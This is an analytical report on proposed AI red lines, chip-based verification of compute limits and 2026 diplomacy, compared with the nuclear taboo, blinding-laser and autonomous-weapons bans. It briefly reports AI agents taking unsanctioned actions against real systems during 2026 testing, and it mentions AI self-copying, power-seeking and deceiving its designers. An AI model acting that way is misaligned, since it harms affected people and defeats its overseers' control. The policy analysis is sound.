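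BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the end of these crises to "mutual confidence", meaning that each side trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. This confidence rests on shared fear, but it also resembles the tradition of non-use, because each crisis that ends in time gives both governments more reason to expect that the next one will too.

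### The forecasts so far

Watts warned in 2013 of growing danger over the next ten or twenty years, and he considered the firebreak between India and Pakistan fairly narrow on both sides. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, had told him in November 2011 that there was "a very real chance" of nuclear use in South Asia within five to ten years. Those ten years passed without nuclear use there, and more than half of Watts's twenty years have also passed without it.

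This is only modest evidence against them. Suppose a pessimist in 2013 put the chance of nuclear use over twenty years at 50 percent and an optimist put it at 10 percent, with the risk spread evenly. The chance of getting through the first thirteen years would be:

- pessimist: 0.5^(13/20) = 64 percent
- optimist: 0.9^(13/20) = 93 percent

Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the optimist about 59 percent.

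Schelling was more hopeful. He said in 2005 that few people in the 1950s or 1960s would have expected the Soviet Union to lose a war in Afghanistan while behaving as if nuclear weapons did not exist. If Soviet leaders could come to share the inhibition, leaders of newer nuclear states might too. He thought Indian and Pakistani leaders might hold back either because they shared the taboo or because they feared retaliation. He worried most that a military emergency would tempt one of them into a "limited experiment" with the weapons. The Nasr missile, which Pakistan tested six years later, is designed for such an emergency. The comparison with Afghanistan is also least helpful in that case, because the Soviet Union could lose that war and survive, whereas Pakistani leaders might not expect to survive an Indian army advancing on Lahore.

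Tannenwald is closer to the pessimists, because she finds the taboo weak in Pakistan and thinks India has been undermining its own taboo. The political scientist Paul Kapur replies that India behaves no worse than the superpowers did when the taboo arose. Tannenwald accepts the comparison but argues that a state that retreats from a stricter standard still weakens the norm. In APLN's *The Nuclear Taboo & South Asia*, the Indian analyst Manpreet Sethi answers that the taboo restrains India and Pakistan as much as before and is at risk everywhere.

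Since 2013, India and Pakistan have shown that they can fight at a higher level than many people thought safe. India would not cross the Line of Control in 1999, but it bombed Pakistan in 2019 and hit air bases near the capital in 2025. This may mean that Pakistan's nuclear threshold is higher than its threats suggest. India may also go further in each conflict until it unknowingly crosses that threshold.

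None of these crises came close to meeting Kidwai's first two conditions, the loss of much territory or of much of the armed forces. His economic condition is less remote. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty that guarantees Pakistan most of its river water, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion as an act of war, though India does not yet have the dams to hold back much of the flow.

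## Which uses or kinds of AI have been proposed for absolute prohibition?

An AI red line is a proposed limit on the development, behaviour or use of AI that is meant to hold however large the expected benefit of crossing it. Scientists and campaigners have made four main proposals since 2024. The earliest is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In September 2025 two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

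The other two proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it. A month later Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, drafted an international agreement to postpone superintelligence.

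| Limit on | Example | Source | Who would have to obey | Likely evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No "delegation of nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI systems" | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Governments and armed forces | Inspections or leaks |
| Behaviour | No system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | IDAIS | Developers | Tests of the system |
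| Development | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | Anyone with enough chips | Records of chips and their use |

### Limits on use

A limit on use restricts people and institutions but leaves the technology legal. Besides nuclear command, examples from the campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and systems that pretend to be human. The rights group Global Partners Digital (2026) would add predictive policing.

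Some of these proposed bans already have official support. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons. The following year, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, asked UN members to make human control legally binding, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025). All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. But the recommendation is not legally binding, and China, which adopted it, still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

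Some breaches of these limits are easier to detect than others. Anyone can notice a chatbot that claims to be human, but outsiders are unlikely to find out how much a nuclear command system relies on software.

### Limits on behaviour

The scientists in Beijing wanted no AI system to do, or in most cases even be able to do, any of five things:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
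- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines

Most of these lines cover abilities, so a developer could cross one by building a system that never causes harm. Detecting a violation would therefore require testing for the ability. IDAIS wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The line on deception helps keep the tests reliable, since a good result means little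 if a system can hide its abilities.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes similar examples and adds a "termination principle", which would ban the development of any AI system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

Recent tests suggest that crossing some of these lines is no longer hypothetical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) says that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Testers can evidently catch some misbehaviour, but this misbehaviour happened before the systems were released, so a rule that covered only deployment would have applied too late to prevent it.

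The campaign later reported that the same six areas of concern had "surfaced independently" at six workshops in five countries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is modest evidence of consensus, because the campaign convened the workshops itself and people who agree that hacking is a concern may still disagree about which hacking tools to ban.

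### Limits on development

The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is only about thirty words long and does not specify which research would count as developing superintelligence, or who would check.

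*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban the use of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train any model. Training means fitting a model to data, and the number of operations is a rough guide to how capable the model can become. Schwab and colleagues note that California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most advanced ones) applies only above 10²⁶ operations, which is 100 times the proposed limit.

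Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. They would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

One small cluster could not break the ban quickly, but 60 secretly linked together could do it in about a month. Researchers also keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence, although inspectors would find this research much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could weaken the agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

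### The precedents that proposers cite

The scientists in Beijing recalled that international coordination had helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The campaign cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention among its precedents. Inspectors under the chemical treaty have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The campaign also suggests a verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues also drew on arms-control treaties, while the superintelligence statement mentions no precedent.

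The campaign also cites the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as evidence that smaller states and campaigners can create binding law when the great powers refuse to join. But that treaty does not bind the nuclear-armed states, and a similar AI treaty would not bind the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models.

### What the law already forbids

The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone, and reading people's emotions at work or school. The bans took effect in February 2025. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

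All eight prohibitions essentially limit how AI is used. The Act exempts military and national security systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons or nuclear command. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not ban a model for what it can do.

The match with the proposed red lines is worse elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty "middle powers", including the EU, that have influence as markets or regulators but no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. One co-author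 works at The Future Society, which helps run the campaign for red lines, but others can check the laws and policies the study is based on.

### Are the lines vague, unverifiable or misdirected?

Much of the proposed wording is vague. Regulators would have to decide when a system increases its power "unduly" and when human control is "meaningful". Many of the proposed bans are also conditional rather than absolute. For instance, a system would be allowed to improve itself if a human approves, and companies would be allowed to develop superintelligence once scientists and the public are satisfied.

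The campaign answers that it does not endorse any specific lines, and that scientists and diplomats should define them together. This position helped it attract a wide range of signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The position also postpones the hardest disagreements, because a company can support red lines in general and still oppose any that would stop its next model.

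Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to the superintelligence statement for a different reason. He argued that nobody could show superintelligence to be safe without building it, so a ban would in practice lead governments to authorise an institution to build it, which could concentrate power dangerously. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compares the proposal to the rules for medicines, which require a company to prove that a drug is safe before selling it. The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on developers, but it does not fully answer Ball, because a company can make a new drug and test it on a few volunteers, whereas supporters of the ban think that merely creating a superintelligence could be catastrophic.

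Verification is difficult because private companies hold most of the information about what their models can do. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study which argues that this private control of information, rivalry between governments and weak institutions together block meaningful global coordination, and that coordination will be feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their argument is strongest for large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But testing a model's behaviour requires access to the model, which a company or government could refuse.

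Critics who think the lines target the wrong thing disagree about the right target. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues examine, thinks middle powers cannot constrain American developers and should concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. Global Partners Digital also wants limits on use, but to protect privacy, equality and autonomy. But Schwab and colleagues point out that training largely determines some dangers, such as whether a model can generate sexual images of children, and that every system built on the model inherits them. Limits on use are easier for most governments to enforce, but they do little about a system that escapes its developer's control before anyone uses it.

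### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments have moved towards testing and oversight rather than prohibition. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene governments when AI passed agreed capability thresholds (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Convening governments is a much weaker response than requiring a developer to stop. The United States and China did not sign the call.

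A week later, American technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House to police themselves, Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports.

President Macron of France then hosted the Paris Call of 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, share information about serious incidents and comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They did not ban any use or capability. The developers' promise to have mechanisms for shutting down their models comes closest to a red line, but it covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

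Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the declaration on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the initial signatories did not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, which helps run the campaign for red lines, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

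On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (Dominican Republic Post, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). He wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). His demands on weapons were closer to absolute prohibitions. He supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and the next day he told the Security Council that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

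As of 5 December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement on red lines that the campaign wanted by the end of the year. The campaign had also suggested two smaller steps for 2026: a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments launching talks on a treaty. There is no public sign of either. In late November, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions, and his timetable runs well into 2027.

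## Which features of nuclear restraint could carry over to AI?

The nuclear taboo forbids only the first use of nuclear weapons, and governments went on designing, testing, building and deploying them. Many AI proposals go further. A ban on superintelligence would stop anyone from building it, and the scientists who met in Beijing wanted AI systems to lack most dangerous abilities, whether or not anybody used those abilities.

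Tannenwald concluded that it is easier to ban the use of nuclear weapons than the weapons themselves. In her account, decades of UN disarmament talks did far more to make the weapons disreputable than to reduce their numbers. She also observed that such prohibitions seldom begin as absolute ones, and that the exceptions people accept as legitimate narrow gradually. A gradual approach can work for a weapon that stays unused while opinion changes. It would work badly for superintelligence if merely creating it could be catastrophic, as supporters of a ban believe.

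The closest nuclear parallel to a ban on developing superintelligence is the NPT, which forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues drew on it for their draft agreement, but they point out that the NPT was meant to contain a threat that already existed, while their agreement is meant to prevent one from arising. The NPT also let five states keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would apply to every country, including the two best placed to build it.

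In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Eoin McNamara uses "nuclear taboo" for the stigma on governments that consider operating outside the NPT. This stigma is more relevant to bans on development than Tannenwald's taboo on first use. He thinks a global treaty could attach a similar stigma to especially dangerous kinds of AI.

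He also sees limits to stigma. It was only one of several safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, which are hard to make well, whereas many AI technologies are easy to copy once developed. AI also affects so much of society that governments would struggle to agree on which dangers to stigmatise. He suggests starting with narrow military uses and backing any stigma with licences and chip tracking. Four countries outside the NPT now have nuclear weapons, which supports his caution.

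### The argument over the analogy

Politicians and executives already compare AI with nuclear technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI counterpart to the American nuclear regulator.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of the lessons concern institutions, treaties and strategy, and the taboo plays a small part. She also reports critics' argument that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Critics also say that private companies build most AI, that software is hard to detect, and that there is no agreement on the danger like the one that supposedly existed after Hiroshima.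 *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that leadership in AI brings prestige, so restraint looks like weakness.

Hatz replies that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even if it doesn't provide a model to copy. The comparison gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead would probably meet the same objection.

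The idea that a failed comparison also counts as a lesson is a good reason to study nuclear history. It gives little support for copying nuclear rules, because it means no difference between the two technologies can count against the analogy. Hatz also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, which may have removed some sceptics from her sample.

Detection looks feasible for very large training runs but much harder for copies of a trained model. An article in Persuasion argues that governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced AI, like a nuclear weapon, requires a large and traceable industrial process. Mauricio Baker, in a work Hatz reviews, similarly concludes that if inspectors concentrate on chips, they could reduce the difficulty of detection to a level that nuclear arms control has handled. Another work in Hatz's review points out that chips give off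 no radiation, and that controlling them does little once somebody has released a trained model.

### Seven features, three proposed lines

Which features could carry over depends on the line governments want to draw. The table compares three possible lines: no AI system may authorise a nuclear launch, no AI system may copy itself without permission, and nobody may build superintelligence.

| Feature of nuclear restraint | Launch by AI | Unauthorised copying | Superintelligence |
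|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised difference of kind | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Single, unmistakable breach | Only if a launch follows | No | Doubtful |
| Remembered catastrophe | Borrowed from Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None | None |
| Decades of abstention | Apparently, but with little temptation | No | No, since nobody could yet build it |
| Little everyday gain from crossing | Yes, apart from a military one | Yes for the act, no for the ability | No |
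| Few actors under central control | Yes, nine governments | No | A few companies, for now |
| Institutions and movements | Strong, mostly inherited | New and small | Growing, but facing strong interests |

The rule "no machine may order a nuclear launch" is almost as simple as Schelling's "no nuclear weapons", but it becomes less clear when software chooses which warnings and options a president sees. A president who has six minutes to decide and approves whatever the computer recommends has only formal control. An AI copying itself is also a recognisable act, but engineers routinely let AI agents install software and start other agents, so people would argue about what somebody had approved.

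Superintelligence has no clear boundary like the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. A 2022 forum post, *Where are the red lines for AI?*, asks at what point systems go from harmless to dangerous. It lists properties that might matter, including breadth of ability, opaqueness, computing power and a system's awareness of its own place in the world, but all of them vary by degree. A limit on training computation is easier to measure, but without negotiating, rivals would not settle on 10²⁴ operations, just as they would not settle on a one-kiloton limit for nuclear weapons.

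Governments could define a forbidden class of AI even without a natural boundary. People had to create the nuclear line too. Tannenwald describes putting an object in a separate category as a first step in stigmatising it, and the United Nations did this for nuclear weapons in 1948. For AI, governments would have to agree on the definition first and revise it as training methods improved.

A nuclear explosion is hard to miss or deny, but a government could hand launch authority to software and keep this secret for years, as the United States did with Eisenhower's advance permission to his generals. Other countries might learn of the breach only when missiles were launched. A developer might find evidence of unauthorised copying of an AI system in its own records, but a copy running on somebody else's computers could go unnoticed.

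Experts would probably disagree about whether a particular system counted as superintelligent. The harm might also be gradual. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to the uncertain, cascading effects of a nuclear winter rather than the sudden destruction of a nuclear war. If that is right, people could argue for years about what had caused the damage, and there would be no clear moment when somebody crossed the line.

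No government is known to have let AI authorise a nuclear launch. This record is less impressive than the record of not using nuclear weapons, because until recently no software could have made such a decision competently. There is no comparable record for unauthorised copying, and in 2026 AI agents acted against real systems during tests, which shows that developers cannot yet count on them to obey. Nobody has built superintelligence, but only because nobody has been able to, whereas Eisenhower chose not to use nuclear weapons when he had them and had generals who wanted to use them.

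Ordinary life does not depend on using nuclear weapons or on letting AI launch them, so people lose nothing by forbidding either. The temptation to let AI launch them is military, because software might still retaliate after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Hardly anyone benefits from AI copying itself without authorisation. But the scientists in Beijing wanted to rule out the ability as well as the act, and an agent needs the same ability to set up software on new machines for much legitimate work.

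Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anybody developing a technology that no one can control, so all governments should be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. He may be right about superintelligence itself, but each step towards it can bring profits and military advantages, and a government that doubts the danger will see only those gains. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both limited only by money and physical constraints.

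Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and each has a leader who can forbid using them. Those leaders also need allies and trading partners, which makes them vulnerable to stigma. The companies closest to superintelligence are also few, but they answer to shareholders and customers as well as governments. *The Tragedy of Productivity* predicts that more developers will join them as better algorithms reduce the cost of development.

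The line against AI systems copying themselves has a more basic problem, because the offender could be a program, which has no reputation to protect. Payne, whose language models expressed no horror at nuclear use, suggests that AI systems may not fully inherit the nuclear taboo if it rests partly on people's emotional responses to images of Hiroshima. Stigma would therefore have to fall on the people who build or release systems that can copy themselves.

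A taboo would not restrain everyone. Tannenwald thought terrorists might relish breaking the nuclear taboo, and she recommended strict physical controls on weapons and materials. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems built for hacking. These systems are cheap and their use is easy to deny, and a state cannot show inspectors the software flaws it plans to exploit without making those flaws worthless. The paper predicts that criminals and rogue states would ignore a prohibition, so it recommends better defences alongside efforts to stop such systems from spreading.

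Fear of retaliation also restrained nuclear-armed states, and some strategists want an equivalent for AI. Hatz describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which rival powers would threaten to sabotage each other's projects to deter any of them from seeking superintelligence on its own. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment for an obvious attack, this would require governments to detect secret progress and judge when it had gone too far. Sabotage based on a mistaken judgement could start a war.

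Institutions helped the nuclear stigma grow. The United Nations, for example, gave critics a permanent forum even when the great powers ignored them. Much of this institutional support carries over to the line against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which the American and Chinese presidents also backed in a 2024 statement. Campaigns against self-copying AI systems and superintelligence are only a few years old, and they oppose some of the world's richest companies. They could still succeed, since the nuclear stigma survived the American government's efforts during much of the 1950s to make nuclear weapons respectable.

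A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons fits the nuclear pattern best, largely because it is itself a limit on nuclear weapons. People already dread these weapons, and the ban would forbid one more way of setting them off. Its success would be weak evidence that a stigma could attach to AI itself.

### Did it take two destroyed cities?

The most serious objection is that the taboo arose only after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and survivors could describe what had happened. In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima broke the rules of the American occupation to hold the first rally openly demanding the abolition of the atomic bomb. Monuments and annual ceremonies have since kept the memory alive. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and if the worst fears about superintelligence are correct, nobody would survive one.

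But the bombings did not create the stigma by themselves. Most Americans approved of them, and public opposition spread widely only after a much smaller disaster, the fallout from the 1954 test at Bikini Atoll. A limited AI disaster might have a similar effect if it had identifiable victims and an undisputed cause.

Some of the stigma against nuclear weapons also came from the stigma against poison gas. In June 1945, before the bombings, a group of atomic scientists suggested in the Franck report that public disapproval might prevent the use of atomic bombs, as it had prevented the use of gas. After the war, American officials worried about this comparison and played down reports of radiation sickness. So revulsion at an old technology can extend to a new one. But the revulsion at gas came from its use in the First World War, so even this part of the stigma began with a catastrophe, thirty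 years earlier.

Prohibitions made before a weapon's first use are a better test. The best known concerns lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. Sweden and Switzerland sought a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four meetings of experts. The ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* recounts that the experts disagreed about whether existing law already forbade such lasers, but most wanted a specific rule. The United States opposed such a rule at first but came to support it. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that banned the use and transfer of these lasers. Campaigners could make their case before the weapons were used because people could already imagine losing their sight.

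Human Rights Watch cites the protocol against permanently blinding lasers as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons before they spread. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agrees that the ban has been remarkably successful, but attributes this to how little it restricted armies. They could still use lasers to kill, to dazzle enemies temporarily, and to aim, even if aiming sometimes blinded people by accident. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they had other ways of doing the same job.

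Crootof lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. It helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, resembles weapons that states already regulate, and is unlikely to disrupt society or the military. A narrow rule and detectable violations also help. A ban on AI launch authority meets several of these conditions, because the rule is narrow and a human can make the decision instead. Violations would be hard to detect, however. A ban on superintelligence fails most of the conditions, partly because supporters of superintelligence expect it to do things that nothing else can.

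Other early bans had mixed results. In 1899, European powers agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas. The German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, which arguably complied with the agreement's wording, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has been more successful. It forbade states to put nuclear weapons in orbit before any had done so, and none is known to have done so since. But missiles based on land and at sea already served the same purpose, so this ban also required little sacrifice. These cases show that states can agree to a prohibition before a catastrophe, but none required powerful states to give up something they badly wanted.

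### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, is the clearest attempt so far to stigmatise a military use of AI. Academics organised against these weapons in 2009. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and by 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. It copied methods that had worked against landmines and got the subject onto the UN's agenda within a year.

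The campaign against autonomous weapons has found them hard to stigmatise. Photographs of people who had lost limbs to landmines helped to win a treaty in 1997, but autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. A drone that chooses its own target may look exactly like one with a remote pilot, and engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon through software. The name "killer robots" attracts attention but also makes the danger sound like science fiction.

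The campaign's main legal argument, that machines could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, also has a weakness, because better machines might be able to. The argument that no machine should decide to kill a person does not depend on how well the machine performs. It is closer to the nuclear taboo, which applies however small and accurate the weapon is.

Countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to begin talks on binding rules for AI weapons. Guterres had wanted the talks to begin that year, and seven countries proposed starting them. The conference worked by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the relevant convention could block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

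*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article for a group that favours a treaty, reports that most countries had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. During the last night, they replaced "protocol" with "instrument" in the text, and then dropped "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia objected. Russia still refused, even after these countries had stopped insisting that the result be binding.

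The failure to get a treaty on autonomous weapons does not prove that the stigma against them has failed. The nuclear taboo grew for decades without a treaty, against the wishes of the United States, and the states that wanted to ban landmines eventually negotiated outside the UN. Polls in many countries have found majorities against autonomous weapons. Their use in war is more worrying for the campaign. The nuclear taboo grew stronger with each year that nobody used the bomb, but activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts. If armies come to rely on them, repeated use will make the weapons seem normal.
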